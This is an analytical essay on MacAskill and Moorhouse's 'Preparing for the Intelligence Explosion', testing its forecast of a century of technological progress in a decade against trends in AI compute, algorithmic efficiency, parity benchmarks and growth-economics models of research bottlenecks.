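# The "century in a decade" argument in MacAskill and Moorhouse's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

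## What the paper claims and how the argument is built

The "century in a decade" argument is that once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, a hundred years' worth of technological progress would probably happen in less than ten. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher and a founding figure of the effective altruism movement, and Fin Moorhouse make this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published on 11 March 2025. Both work at Forethought, an organisation that studies how humanity could do well if AI progress turns out to be extremely fast. In *Will there be an intelligence explosion*, the podcast host Toby introduces Moorhouse as a research fellow at Forethought who previously worked at Longview Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute.

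MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against what they call the "all or nothing" view, which they think is common among people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans. On this view, the outcome depends entirely on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. If alignment fails, humanity loses control for good, and if it succeeds, people can hand their remaining problems to the aligned superintelligence, so either way there is little point in working on anything else beforehand. In a footnote to the June 2025 preprint of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they cite a 2011 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a 2021 post by Beth Barnes as examples, but say they do not mean to attribute the view to the whole field of AI governance.

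MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that misaligned AI is dangerous. They call the risk of an AI takeover more neglected than it should be, and they treat it briefly only because others have covered it at length. But they argue that a world with aligned AI would still have many other problems and would have to deal with them very fast. If technology kept to its usual pace, governments could address new weapons, the legal status of digital minds and property claims in space one at a time, over generations. The case for starting now therefore depends heavily on the forecast that technology will speed up and make these problems arrive together.

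### Good and Amodei

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. His argument depends on this loop, in which intelligence improves intelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the phrase more broadly to mean a rise in what all AI systems can do collectively, which can happen simply because more copies are running.

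A closer parallel is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei guessed that such AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He thought that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that more talent would have produced many of them sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR, for instance, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei was very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year, because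 experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others.

MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Amodei's "country of geniuses" line in their conclusion, and their tenfold speed-up is about the same size as his. But Amodei focused on biology and medicine, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and work that runs on simulations, and name drug development as a field that would speed up less. Both forecasts start from the arrival of sufficiently capable AI rather than from a calendar date. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei thought such systems might be only one to two years away.

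### The vocabulary

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Century in a decade | As much technological progress in ten years as a hundred years would bring at the past century's average rate | What people would otherwise expect by 2125 arrives within ten years |
| AI research effort | The research-relevant thinking of all AI systems, counted as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much | If replacing every AI system would take 50,000 extra remote researchers, AI research effort is 50,000 |
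| Parity | The point at which AI research effort equals the research effort of all human researchers | Alongside roughly ten million human researchers, AI contributes as much as ten million more would |
| Effective compute | Physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms | Ten times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient make thirty times the effective compute |
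| Software feedback loop | AI improves AI software, and each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, so progress sustains itself without more hardware | AI researchers double the performance of the next generation, which doubles it again; if later gains kept shrinking, progress would fade |
| Intelligence explosion | A very rapid and sustained rise in the collective capabilities of AI systems | AI research effort goes from 100,000 to more than ten million in a few years and keeps rising |
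| Total factor productivity (TFP) | Output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital used; economists' usual measure of technology | A factory makes 10% more with the same workers and machines |
| Technology explosion | A large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress | TFP growth goes from about 1% a year to more than 10% and stays there |
| Industrial explosion | A rapid and sustained rise in the growth rate of physical production, once robots and AI replace human labour in it | Robots build factories that make more robots, and output doubles every few years or faster |
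| Grand challenges | Developments whose handling strongly affects the value of present and future life | A technology that might let a totalitarian regime seize 1% of all resources permanently |
| Deferral ("punting") | Leaving a problem for aligned superintelligence to solve later | Spending less on manual searches for new drugs because AI may soon do the job far better |

MacAskill and Moorhouse quantify a century of progress using total factor productivity (TFP), taking growth of 1.25% a year as normal. Over a hundred years that compounds to a technology level about 3.5 times as high, and getting there in ten years would take growth of roughly 13% a year. Elsewhere they use "technological progress" very broadly, to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. The two usages can give different results, since a decade of astonishing theorems might count as a century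 of progress in mathematics but barely raise TFP.

The paper is similarly loose about parity. A footnote defines it as AI contributing as much as a doubling of the number of human researchers would. The main text describes it as AI being able to do almost all of the thinking that research involves. An AI workforce that was excellent at proofs and code but poor at choosing research questions might meet only the footnote's definition. The argument works better with the main text's stronger definition, because otherwise research would still have to wait for people to do the tasks AI does badly.

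"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" counts a development as a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least one part in a thousand. That fraction is relative to the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation of perfectly moral people who cooperate fully. This is a lower bar than the name suggests, since a problem can meet it without threatening extinction.

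### The argument in six steps

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not number their steps, but the reasoning separates into six, and the kind of evidence changes along the way.

1. Human research effort grows slowly, at about 4% a year. This is a historical measurement. It comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated average growth of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. Population growth, now around 1% a year and declining, ultimately limits it.
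2. AI research effort grows far faster, at least 25-fold a year by MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate. Behind the figure are measured trends in computing hardware, algorithms and the price of running models. Nobody measures AI research effort itself. They assume that it rises in line with the number of AI researchers the hardware could run, and they grant that there is room for disagreement.
3. AI research effort will probably reach parity. The evidence is benchmark scores and their extrapolation, so this is a forecast with a lot of judgement in it. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that benchmark tasks are well defined and give quick feedback, while real researchers have to choose directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment.
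4. Growth continues after parity. This is a projection from the same trends, combined with estimates of when electricity, chips and data would run short. In the scenario they call conservative, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for another decade.
5. More research effort yields more technology, despite diminishing returns and physical limits. A model from growth economics handles the diminishing returns. For laboratory equipment and slow experiments, they add a rough correction and several informal arguments.
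6. The resulting speed creates problems that alignment alone does not solve. Support for this comes from comparison with the past century and from strategic reasoning about power, timing and institutions.

The argument depends on AI research effort reaching parity with human research effort. Suppose AI contributes 1 unit of effort and humans contribute 100, and that AI effort grows fivefold a year, the conservative rate, while human effort grows 4%. After a year, the total rises from 101 to 109, or about 8%. If AI and humans each start at 100, the total roughly triples, from 200 to 604. Fast growth in AI effort therefore has little effect on the total until AI makes up a large share of it. At the same rates, AI goes from 1% of human effort to parity in just under three years, so the exact date of parity matters less than whether AI reaches it at all.

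### What is conditional, and how sure the authors are

MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade begins soon after parity, not in 2025, and they allow for a lag of a few years before extra research effort produces new technology. If parity came in 2035, the fast decade would end around 2045 or somewhat later. Ordinary productivity growth in the late 2020s would therefore not be evidence against the claim about speed. A long stall in AI capabilities below human level would count against the parity forecast, and without parity the fast decade would not begin. They also make the forecast conditional on a "default path", on which AI developers keep scaling up and there is no collective agreement to slow down.

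The forecast does not depend on a software feedback loop, though readers who know Good's version may well assume that it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of such a loop at roughly even. Their conservative scenario assumes no loop and no further growth in the computation used for training runs, and it still produces more than three hundred years' worth of progress in the decade after parity. AI's research effort can grow without AI becoming smarter than people, because cheaper and more plentiful copies of a human-level system are enough, and their number can rise much faster than 4% a year. A feedback loop would make the explosion bigger and faster. The forecast does not depend on an industrial explosion either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect one to follow from the technology explosion and treat it as a source of further challenges.

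MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI can replace human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is "more likely than not", even after allowing for physical bottlenecks. They think AI is likely to reach parity with human researchers within two decades. They also give an intelligence explosion better than even odds of happening this century, and think it could well start in the next ten years. They accept that scaling could end, that algorithmic progress could slow, and that deep learning could prove no more important than the personal computer or the internet.

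The odds of a century in a decade assume parity, so an overall forecast has to multiply them by the odds of parity, which makes it lower than either estimate. If each were 60%, the overall forecast would be 36%. MacAskill and Moorhouse give no overall figure, and their practical advice does not depend on a high one. Much of the preparation they recommend would waste little if the explosion never came, and they compare it to buying home insurance before there is any smoke.

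The text has also become more cautious since its early versions. In the June 2025 preprint, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it fairly likely that AI would match the best human researchers "within the coming years". The current web text of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has "within the coming decade or two" instead, which fits better with the two-decade estimate in both versions. In a new paragraph, they warn that scaling might plausibly bring "markedly less and less impressive results" and note signs that the returns to pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model, are diminishing faster than before. More of the improvement now comes from training models to reason, and those gains too must eventually slow to the pace at which total computing power grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse also dropped the word "conservatively" from one projection, and they now say explicitly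 that only a significant fraction of AI resources, not most of them, needs to go to research.

Both versions of the paper use the same growth rates in their scenario tables and the same phrase, "more likely than not". The later version adds caution about scaling but leaves the projections unchanged. How much that caution should change them depends on how solid the underlying trends are.

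## How fast AI research effort is growing: the measured trends

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate from three trends that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5x a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year. Together, these make effective training compute grow 13.5x a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse state as "over 10x". They then assume that ten times the effective training compute lets a model of fixed ability run on about a tenth of the computation. The hardware available for running finished models also grows 2.5x a year, which brings the total to 25x. At that rate, a company able to run 1,000 copies of an AI researcher this year could run 25,000 equally good ones next year.

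MacAskill and Moorhouse check the running-cost step against prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). By the time they wrote the paper, a smaller model that scored better on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, cost about $0.04. That is a 500-fold fall in under three years, which they put at around 10x a year, though over the 2.3 years to March 2025 it works out to nearly 15x a year.

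MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25x is probably too low. The figure counts only extra copies, but developers could also use the gains to make each system smarter or let it think for longer. It also leaves out post-training enhancements such as tool use and better prompting. Anthropic informally estimates these enhancements at a further 3x a year, which would raise the total to 75x.

Some of these trends will end. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow roughly another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stop that growth, probably well within a decade. They therefore give two scenarios for the ten years after parity. In the conservative scenario, training runs have already reached their limit by then. In the aggressive one, parity comes early, while training runs can still grow, and a software feedback loop begins.

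| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training runs | No growth | 2x a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x a year | 5x a year |
| Computation for running models | 2x a year | 2.5x a year |
| AI research effort | 5x a year | 25x a year |
| Total growth over the decade | About 10 million-fold (10^7) | About 100 trillion-fold (10^14) |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives its low case as a ten million-fold increase in a table, but as a ten billion-fold increase later in the text. The table's figure is the better one, since growth of 5x a year for ten years comes to just under ten million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a 10,000-fold increase would be enough for a century in a decade, so the error doesn't change their conclusion, but it does reduce the margin from a factor of a million to about a thousand.

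### How well the 25x figure holds up

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort. They get this figure by dividing AI effort's annual growth of 2,400% (25x a year) by human effort's 4%. Annual percentages exaggerate the gap between two quantities that compound at very different speeds. At these rates, AI effort doubles every 11 weeks and human effort doubles in just under 18 years. The ratio of those doubling times, which is also the ratio of the logarithmic growth rates, is about 82.

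The step from training to running costs is a bigger problem. According to the main text, doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model. A footnote supports this with a study of a simple board game, in which ten times more computation in training cut the computation needed during play about 15-fold. But the same footnote gives a less favourable estimate for language models. Their training computation is proportional to model size times the amount of data, and the best results come from increasing both together. Halving a model's size, and so its running cost, without losing ability therefore takes about four times the effective training compute. If that rule is right, tenfold annual growth in effective training compute cuts running costs by only 3.2x a year, and AI research effort grows about 8x a year.

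We can't tell from token prices which rule is right, because they fall for several reasons. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites price falls of 5x to 13x a year at fixed benchmark scores and attributes them partly to competition and better hardware. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, it puts the gain from inference algorithms at about 3x a year. That estimate comes from a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who used open models to control for competition and then divided out the fall in hardware prices, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Cheaper chips also help explain why the stock of computing power grows, so multiplying the full price fall by hardware growth probably counts some of the same gain twice.

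Genewein and colleagues also estimate that effective compute grows about 10x a year, but their figure covers the world's whole stock of AI hardware, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's covers a single training run. Genewein and colleagues combine better chips (1.5x), more spending on chips (2.5x) and better algorithms (3x), so their figure already includes the hardware growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse add by multiplying by 2.5. On this accounting, the number of copies of a given AI that the world could run grows roughly 10x a year, not the 25x that MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate. Genewein and colleagues call their figure conservative and cite one estimate of algorithmic progress at 6x a year, which would raise the total to about 22x.

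The hardware trends have held up. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, slightly more than MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure. In its *Data Insights* for November 2026, Epoch AI also estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x.

The table below combines these inputs in different ways. Only the 25x in the first row is MacAskill and Moorhouse's result. The other results and the whole last column are new calculations.

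| Fall in running costs per year | Growth in hardware per year | Growth in AI research effort per year | Speed relative to human effort (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x, as the paper assumes | 2.5x | 25x | 82 times |
| 3.2x, if halving costs takes four times the training compute | 2.5x | 8x | 53 times |
| 3x, from inference algorithms alone | 2.5x | 7.5x | 51 times |
| 3x, from inference algorithms alone | 4.6x, Epoch AI's figure for agents | 14x | 67 times |

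For AI copies of fixed ability, growth of roughly 8x to 14x a year seems better supported than 25x. Gains in ability would raise that figure, by an amount nobody knows how to measure. Human research effort grows far more slowly than any of these rates, so the second step of the argument is well supported. The conservative scenario is less secure. If the footnote's rule also applies to the scenario's algorithmic gains, AI research effort grows 3.2x a year after parity instead of 5x, or about 100,000-fold over the decade. That is still more than the 10,000-fold growth MacAskill and Moorhouse require, but only by a factor of ten.

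Actual use can temporarily grow faster than all of these rates. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Most of that growth would have to come from giving agents a larger share of existing hardware, so it can't continue for long.

### Whether AI could speed up its own improvement

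A software feedback loop would let algorithms improve much faster than 3x a year. Tom Davidson, a colleague of MacAskill and Moorhouse, expresses the doubling condition for such a loop as a number, *r*. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that a common way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. The feedback makes progress accelerate if *r* is above 1, but diminishing returns prevent this if *r* is below 1.

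Suppose *r* is 0.6 and AI researchers build successors that perform twice as well. Those successors then achieve a gain of about 1.5x, the next generation 1.3x and the one after that 1.2x. Multiplied together, the gains total less than a sixfold improvement, however many generations follow. If *r* were 1.2, the first doubling would lead to a gain of 2.3x, then 2.7x, and the gains would keep growing until something else stopped them.

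MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance in several kinds of software. The roughly even odds come from work MacAskill wrote with Davidson and Rose Hadshar. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a loop would have a lot of room to improve efficiency. By one rough estimate, a person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of 10^24 basic calculations. If a model trained with 10^29 turned out to be about as capable as a person, it would have learned 100,000 times less efficiently, and they doubt that the human brain is anywhere near the limit of efficiency.

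The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need chips. A loop that improves only software has roughly the same hardware throughout. One rule of thumb, which Thomas Kwa (2026) takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, treats research input as labour to the power 0.55 times computation to the power 0.45. By that formula, a thousand times more AI labour on fixed hardware would speed research up about 45-fold. Doubling the labour would raise research input by only 46%, so *r* would have to exceed about 1.8 for the loop to sustain itself. If thinking replaces experiments less well than the formula assumes, a shortage of chips would soon limit what extra AI researchers could contribute.

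Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computation were substitutes, which favours a feedback loop. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier models, the two were complements, which points to a bottleneck. Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Better algorithms reduce the computation a small experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. An experiment at frontier scale takes up a large share of the hardware however good the algorithms are.

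Davidson also considers algorithms that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. If a company discovers such an algorithm and then trains a much bigger model with it, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from the bigger run, and the estimate of *r* is too high for a loop on fixed hardware. Davidson accepts this but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before training runs have grown much. Davidson acknowledges that this is a guess about what companies do privately. The numbers in the post are invented for illustration, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real ones.

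In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This acceleration counts against the warning about diminishing returns to pretraining that MacAskill and Moorhouse added to their paper.

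The steep stretch is weaker evidence for a feedback loop. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power all at once. If so, the steepness reflects catching up, and the curve should flatten out. Loss is also an incomplete measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

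### How close AI is to parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse based their forecast of parity partly on METR's finding that the length of task AI can generally complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* now reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on, which is growth of roughly 10x a year, up from 3.3x. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* estimates that the best models could complete tasks of around 12 to 16 hours in spring 2026. If the faster trend continues, AI will be able to complete tasks that take a full working month by about mid-2027. MacAskill and Moorhouse's extrapolation had AI automating many month-long tasks between 2028 and 2031.

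That extrapolation is naive in the same way as theirs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, built from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed a steady trend. METR (2026) noted in July that most benchmarks of AI research either have no human baseline or have one that stops at 8 or 40 hours. It added that agents might solve textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms used at the frontier.

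It is hard to measure how much AI already helps AI researchers. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI had increased the value of their work by 1.4x to 2x. Such self-reports may be unreliable. In an earlier METR trial, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also judged the results of a newer trial unreliable, mainly because many developers would not take part if it meant working without AI, which probably biased the measured speed-up downwards.

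Kwa started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge 8x as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic model implies that each researcher is √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa estimates about 2.5x, partly because AI speeds up unimportant code the most. The figure could fall to around 2x if the code has become wordier, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. Overall AI progress speeds up less because it also depends on computation. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 2.8x increase in researcher productivity speeds up research as a whole by about 1.8x.

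The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and the team tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Even so, the result surprised people who follow this closely. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating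 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

There is a good alternative explanation for Anthropic's jump in late 2025. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. The usual explanation for that jump is large-scale training in reasoning. Anthropic's jump was about the same size, so it could be the same one-off gain arriving later. A second doubling at either company would be hard to explain this way. METR reported seeing no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so this explanation may be tested fairly soon.

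If Kwa's estimate is right, AI adds more to Anthropic's research than doubling its researchers would, so the company has already passed parity internally by the definition in MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote. It has not met the main text's stronger definition, which covers nearly all research thinking. In April 2026 Anthropic described the acceleration as concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgement. Its staff are also a tiny fraction of the world's roughly ten million researchers, most of whom do work that involves much less coding.

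## How much progress the extra research effort would buy: growth models and early observations

A 100,000-fold rise in AI research effort would not bring 100,000 times as much new technology. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and they tend to make the easiest discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with an equation from growth economics:

Growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

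Here A is the level of technology, measured by TFP, S is total research effort, and α is a constant that sets the starting speed. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. MacAskill and Moorhouse follow Bloom and colleagues in setting it at 0.75, so a hundred times as much research effort makes progress only about 32 times as fast (100^0.75). The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At Bloom and colleagues' value of 2.4, each doubling of technology divides the growth from a given amount of research by 5.3.

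Technology grows at a steady rate when rising research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That rate is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, S. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort growing 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year, which is the normal TFP growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume.

For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/λ), or about 21.5. It then has to grow 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up that pace, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by another 29, so the total increase is about 620-fold.

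Research effort is unlikely to jump 21-fold all at once, and if it grows smoothly, less of the work happens early in the decade. With A and S both starting at 1, the equation's exact solution for this case is A^β = 1 + αβ∫S^λ dt. By a new calculation from this formula, effort must grow roughly 2,700-fold over the decade, or 2.2x a year, to produce a century of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it must double about once a year, which by the same formula yields about 81 years of progress.

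The paper's conservative scenario still easily exceeds the higher threshold. Growing research effort 10-million-fold raises technology about 33-fold, equivalent to 280 years of normal progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives 50-fold and more than 300 years, but the difference hardly matters. Even 100,000-fold growth, the result of the less favourable rule for running costs, yields about 176 years, so the conclusion holds within this model.

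The model might overstate how much duplication reduces the gains from adding researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent effect comes from a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded. Copies of an AI would not get worse as their number grew, so their λ could be closer to 1.

A bigger worry is that the conservative scenario takes exponents estimated from the period since 1930, when effective research effort rose roughly 20-fold, and applies them to a ten million-fold rise in a decade. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an alternative that they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. AI researchers would first take on the tasks that many can do in parallel, until almost all the remaining work had to wait for experiments that run one after another. The growth rate would then rise with the logarithm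 of research effort, so each further tenfold increase in effort would add the same amount to the growth rate.

In this version, technology in the conservative scenario is growing 19.6% a year by the end of the decade, up from 1.5% at the start. That is more than ten times the starting rate, but the average over the decade is about 10.6% a year, which produces only about 70 years of progress. The logarithmic version also omits the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Including it, with β at 2.4, halves the total to about 35 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this model their case "no longer seems clear".

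### What happens if laboratories can't keep up

The calculations so far count only thinking as an input to research. Research also needs equipment, materials and people to run experiments, which MacAskill and Moorhouse add in a footnote. They weight thinking at 70% and physical inputs at 30%, based on labour's share of US research spending. They then allow for AI research effort having to grow 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

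A tenfold allowance is too small by MacAskill and Moorhouse's own formula. If laboratories stay fixed and thinking grows smoothly, thinking must grow about 80,000-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. The conservative scenario still exceeds that threshold by a factor of more than a hundred, but 100,000-fold growth only just exceeds it.

The formula also favors a high estimate because it sets no limit on how much progress extra thinking can produce with the same laboratories. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 1, which the formula assumes, enough astronomers could make up for any shortage of telescopes. Below 1, the supply of telescopes eventually limits progress, however many astronomers are added. The table shows new calculations of that limit and of the progress made in a decade, keeping the 70%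 weight and fixed laboratories.

| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited thinking can multiply research input | Years of progress if thinking grows 100,000-fold | Years of progress if thinking grows ten million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3x | 17 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 17x | 32 | 35 |
| 0.9 | About 50,000x | 75 | 109 |
| 1 | No limit | 103 | 171 |
| Physical inputs not needed | No limit | 176 | 280 |

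The result depends far more on the elasticity than on how fast AI research effort grows. With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times more thinking adds about one year of progress.

Nobody has measured the elasticity between AI thinking and laboratories, but the nearest estimates are well below 0.9. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that implies about 0.5 for the median field. That study looked at how members of research teams complement one another, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They also say the evidence is too poor to rule out a value of 1 or more for AI research.

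Benjamin Jones gives an example from economics, where inverting the matrix for one large regression would take a lifetime by hand but takes a computer a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much, because other parts of the work limit progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. They add that it could reuse old data, and that simulations could replace some experiments in fields such as materials science and biochemistry. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system has already predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed about 80 years to match a year of its output, though they note that a predicted structure does not fully explain what a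 protein does.

They also expect physical inputs to grow. Shortages would make new laboratories very profitable, people could move from thinking jobs to running experiments under AI direction, and robots could later take over that work. Even with unlimited thinking, physical inputs would have to grow about 80-fold over the decade if the elasticity is 0.7, and about 630-fold if it is 0.5. Experiments that were ten times as informative would cut those figures to 8-fold and 63-fold.

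People alone could not supply a 630-fold increase, which would take more than six billion people if all of today's roughly ten million researchers ran experiments. A century of progress in a decade would then need robots that multiply very quickly. That comes close to the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as a consequence of faster technological progress. Their claim that the forecast does not depend on an industrial explosion holds only if thinking can replace physical work fairly well.

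Automating the physical tasks themselves would change the outcome. Benjamin Jones asks what it would take to make progress ten times as fast, the same speed-up as a century in a decade. At an elasticity of 0.5, and with machines already doing half of all research tasks, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that humans still do. Below that share, no amount of intelligence would be enough. If AI took over 60% of those tasks, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as now, and if it took over 80%, only about ten times. These figures are for the initial speed-up, before ideas get harder to find.

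Even if parity means that AI does almost all of the thinking, it does not guarantee that AI can do half of the remaining tasks in a given field. Epoch AI lists 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. Some also involve planning studies, which a more capable AI agent could do without hands, so the count of six probably understates what AI at parity could take over.

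### Whether more research means more productivity

Growth economists apply the same logic to the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back production "weak links", and they assume an elasticity of substitution of only 0.3 between tasks. They take the thinking jobs that a remote worker could do to be a third of US GDP. If AI became infinitely productive at all of these jobs, output would rise by less than a fifth, because the rest of the economy would be no more productive than before.

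That exercise leaves out new ideas, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation and research speed each other up. If machines keep improving as they have across US business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

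The slow simulation is weak evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse because they forecast what happens after parity, while the simulation extends the historical pace of automation and so largely assumes that nothing close to parity arrives soon. The paper is also preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each period, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". Their more useful result is that growth takes off late, when the last weak links disappear. Charles Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

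Erdil and Barnett question the growth equation's assumption that all TFP growth comes from research effort. Epoch AI estimates that formal research and development accounts for about half of US TFP growth since 1988, and about a fifth of growth in output per worker. Much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. If those continued at their usual pace, the half that comes from research would have to speed up about 19-fold to make TFP grow ten times as fast.

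Erdil and Barnett nevertheless expect AI to accelerate growth, perhaps tenfold or more. They think it will do so mainly by automating ordinary work, which would enlarge the economy and pay for more machines, infrastructure and experiments. They expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. They therefore disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse more about what would drive the acceleration and which work would be automated first than about how fast the economy could eventually grow.

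In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that more research output means more progress. They point out that the number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by the available measures stayed constant or slowed. They suspect that overproduction is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when many more are published, attention shifts towards work that is already famous, and career incentives reward safe projects. If they are right, using AI to produce more research would not fix what is slowing progress.

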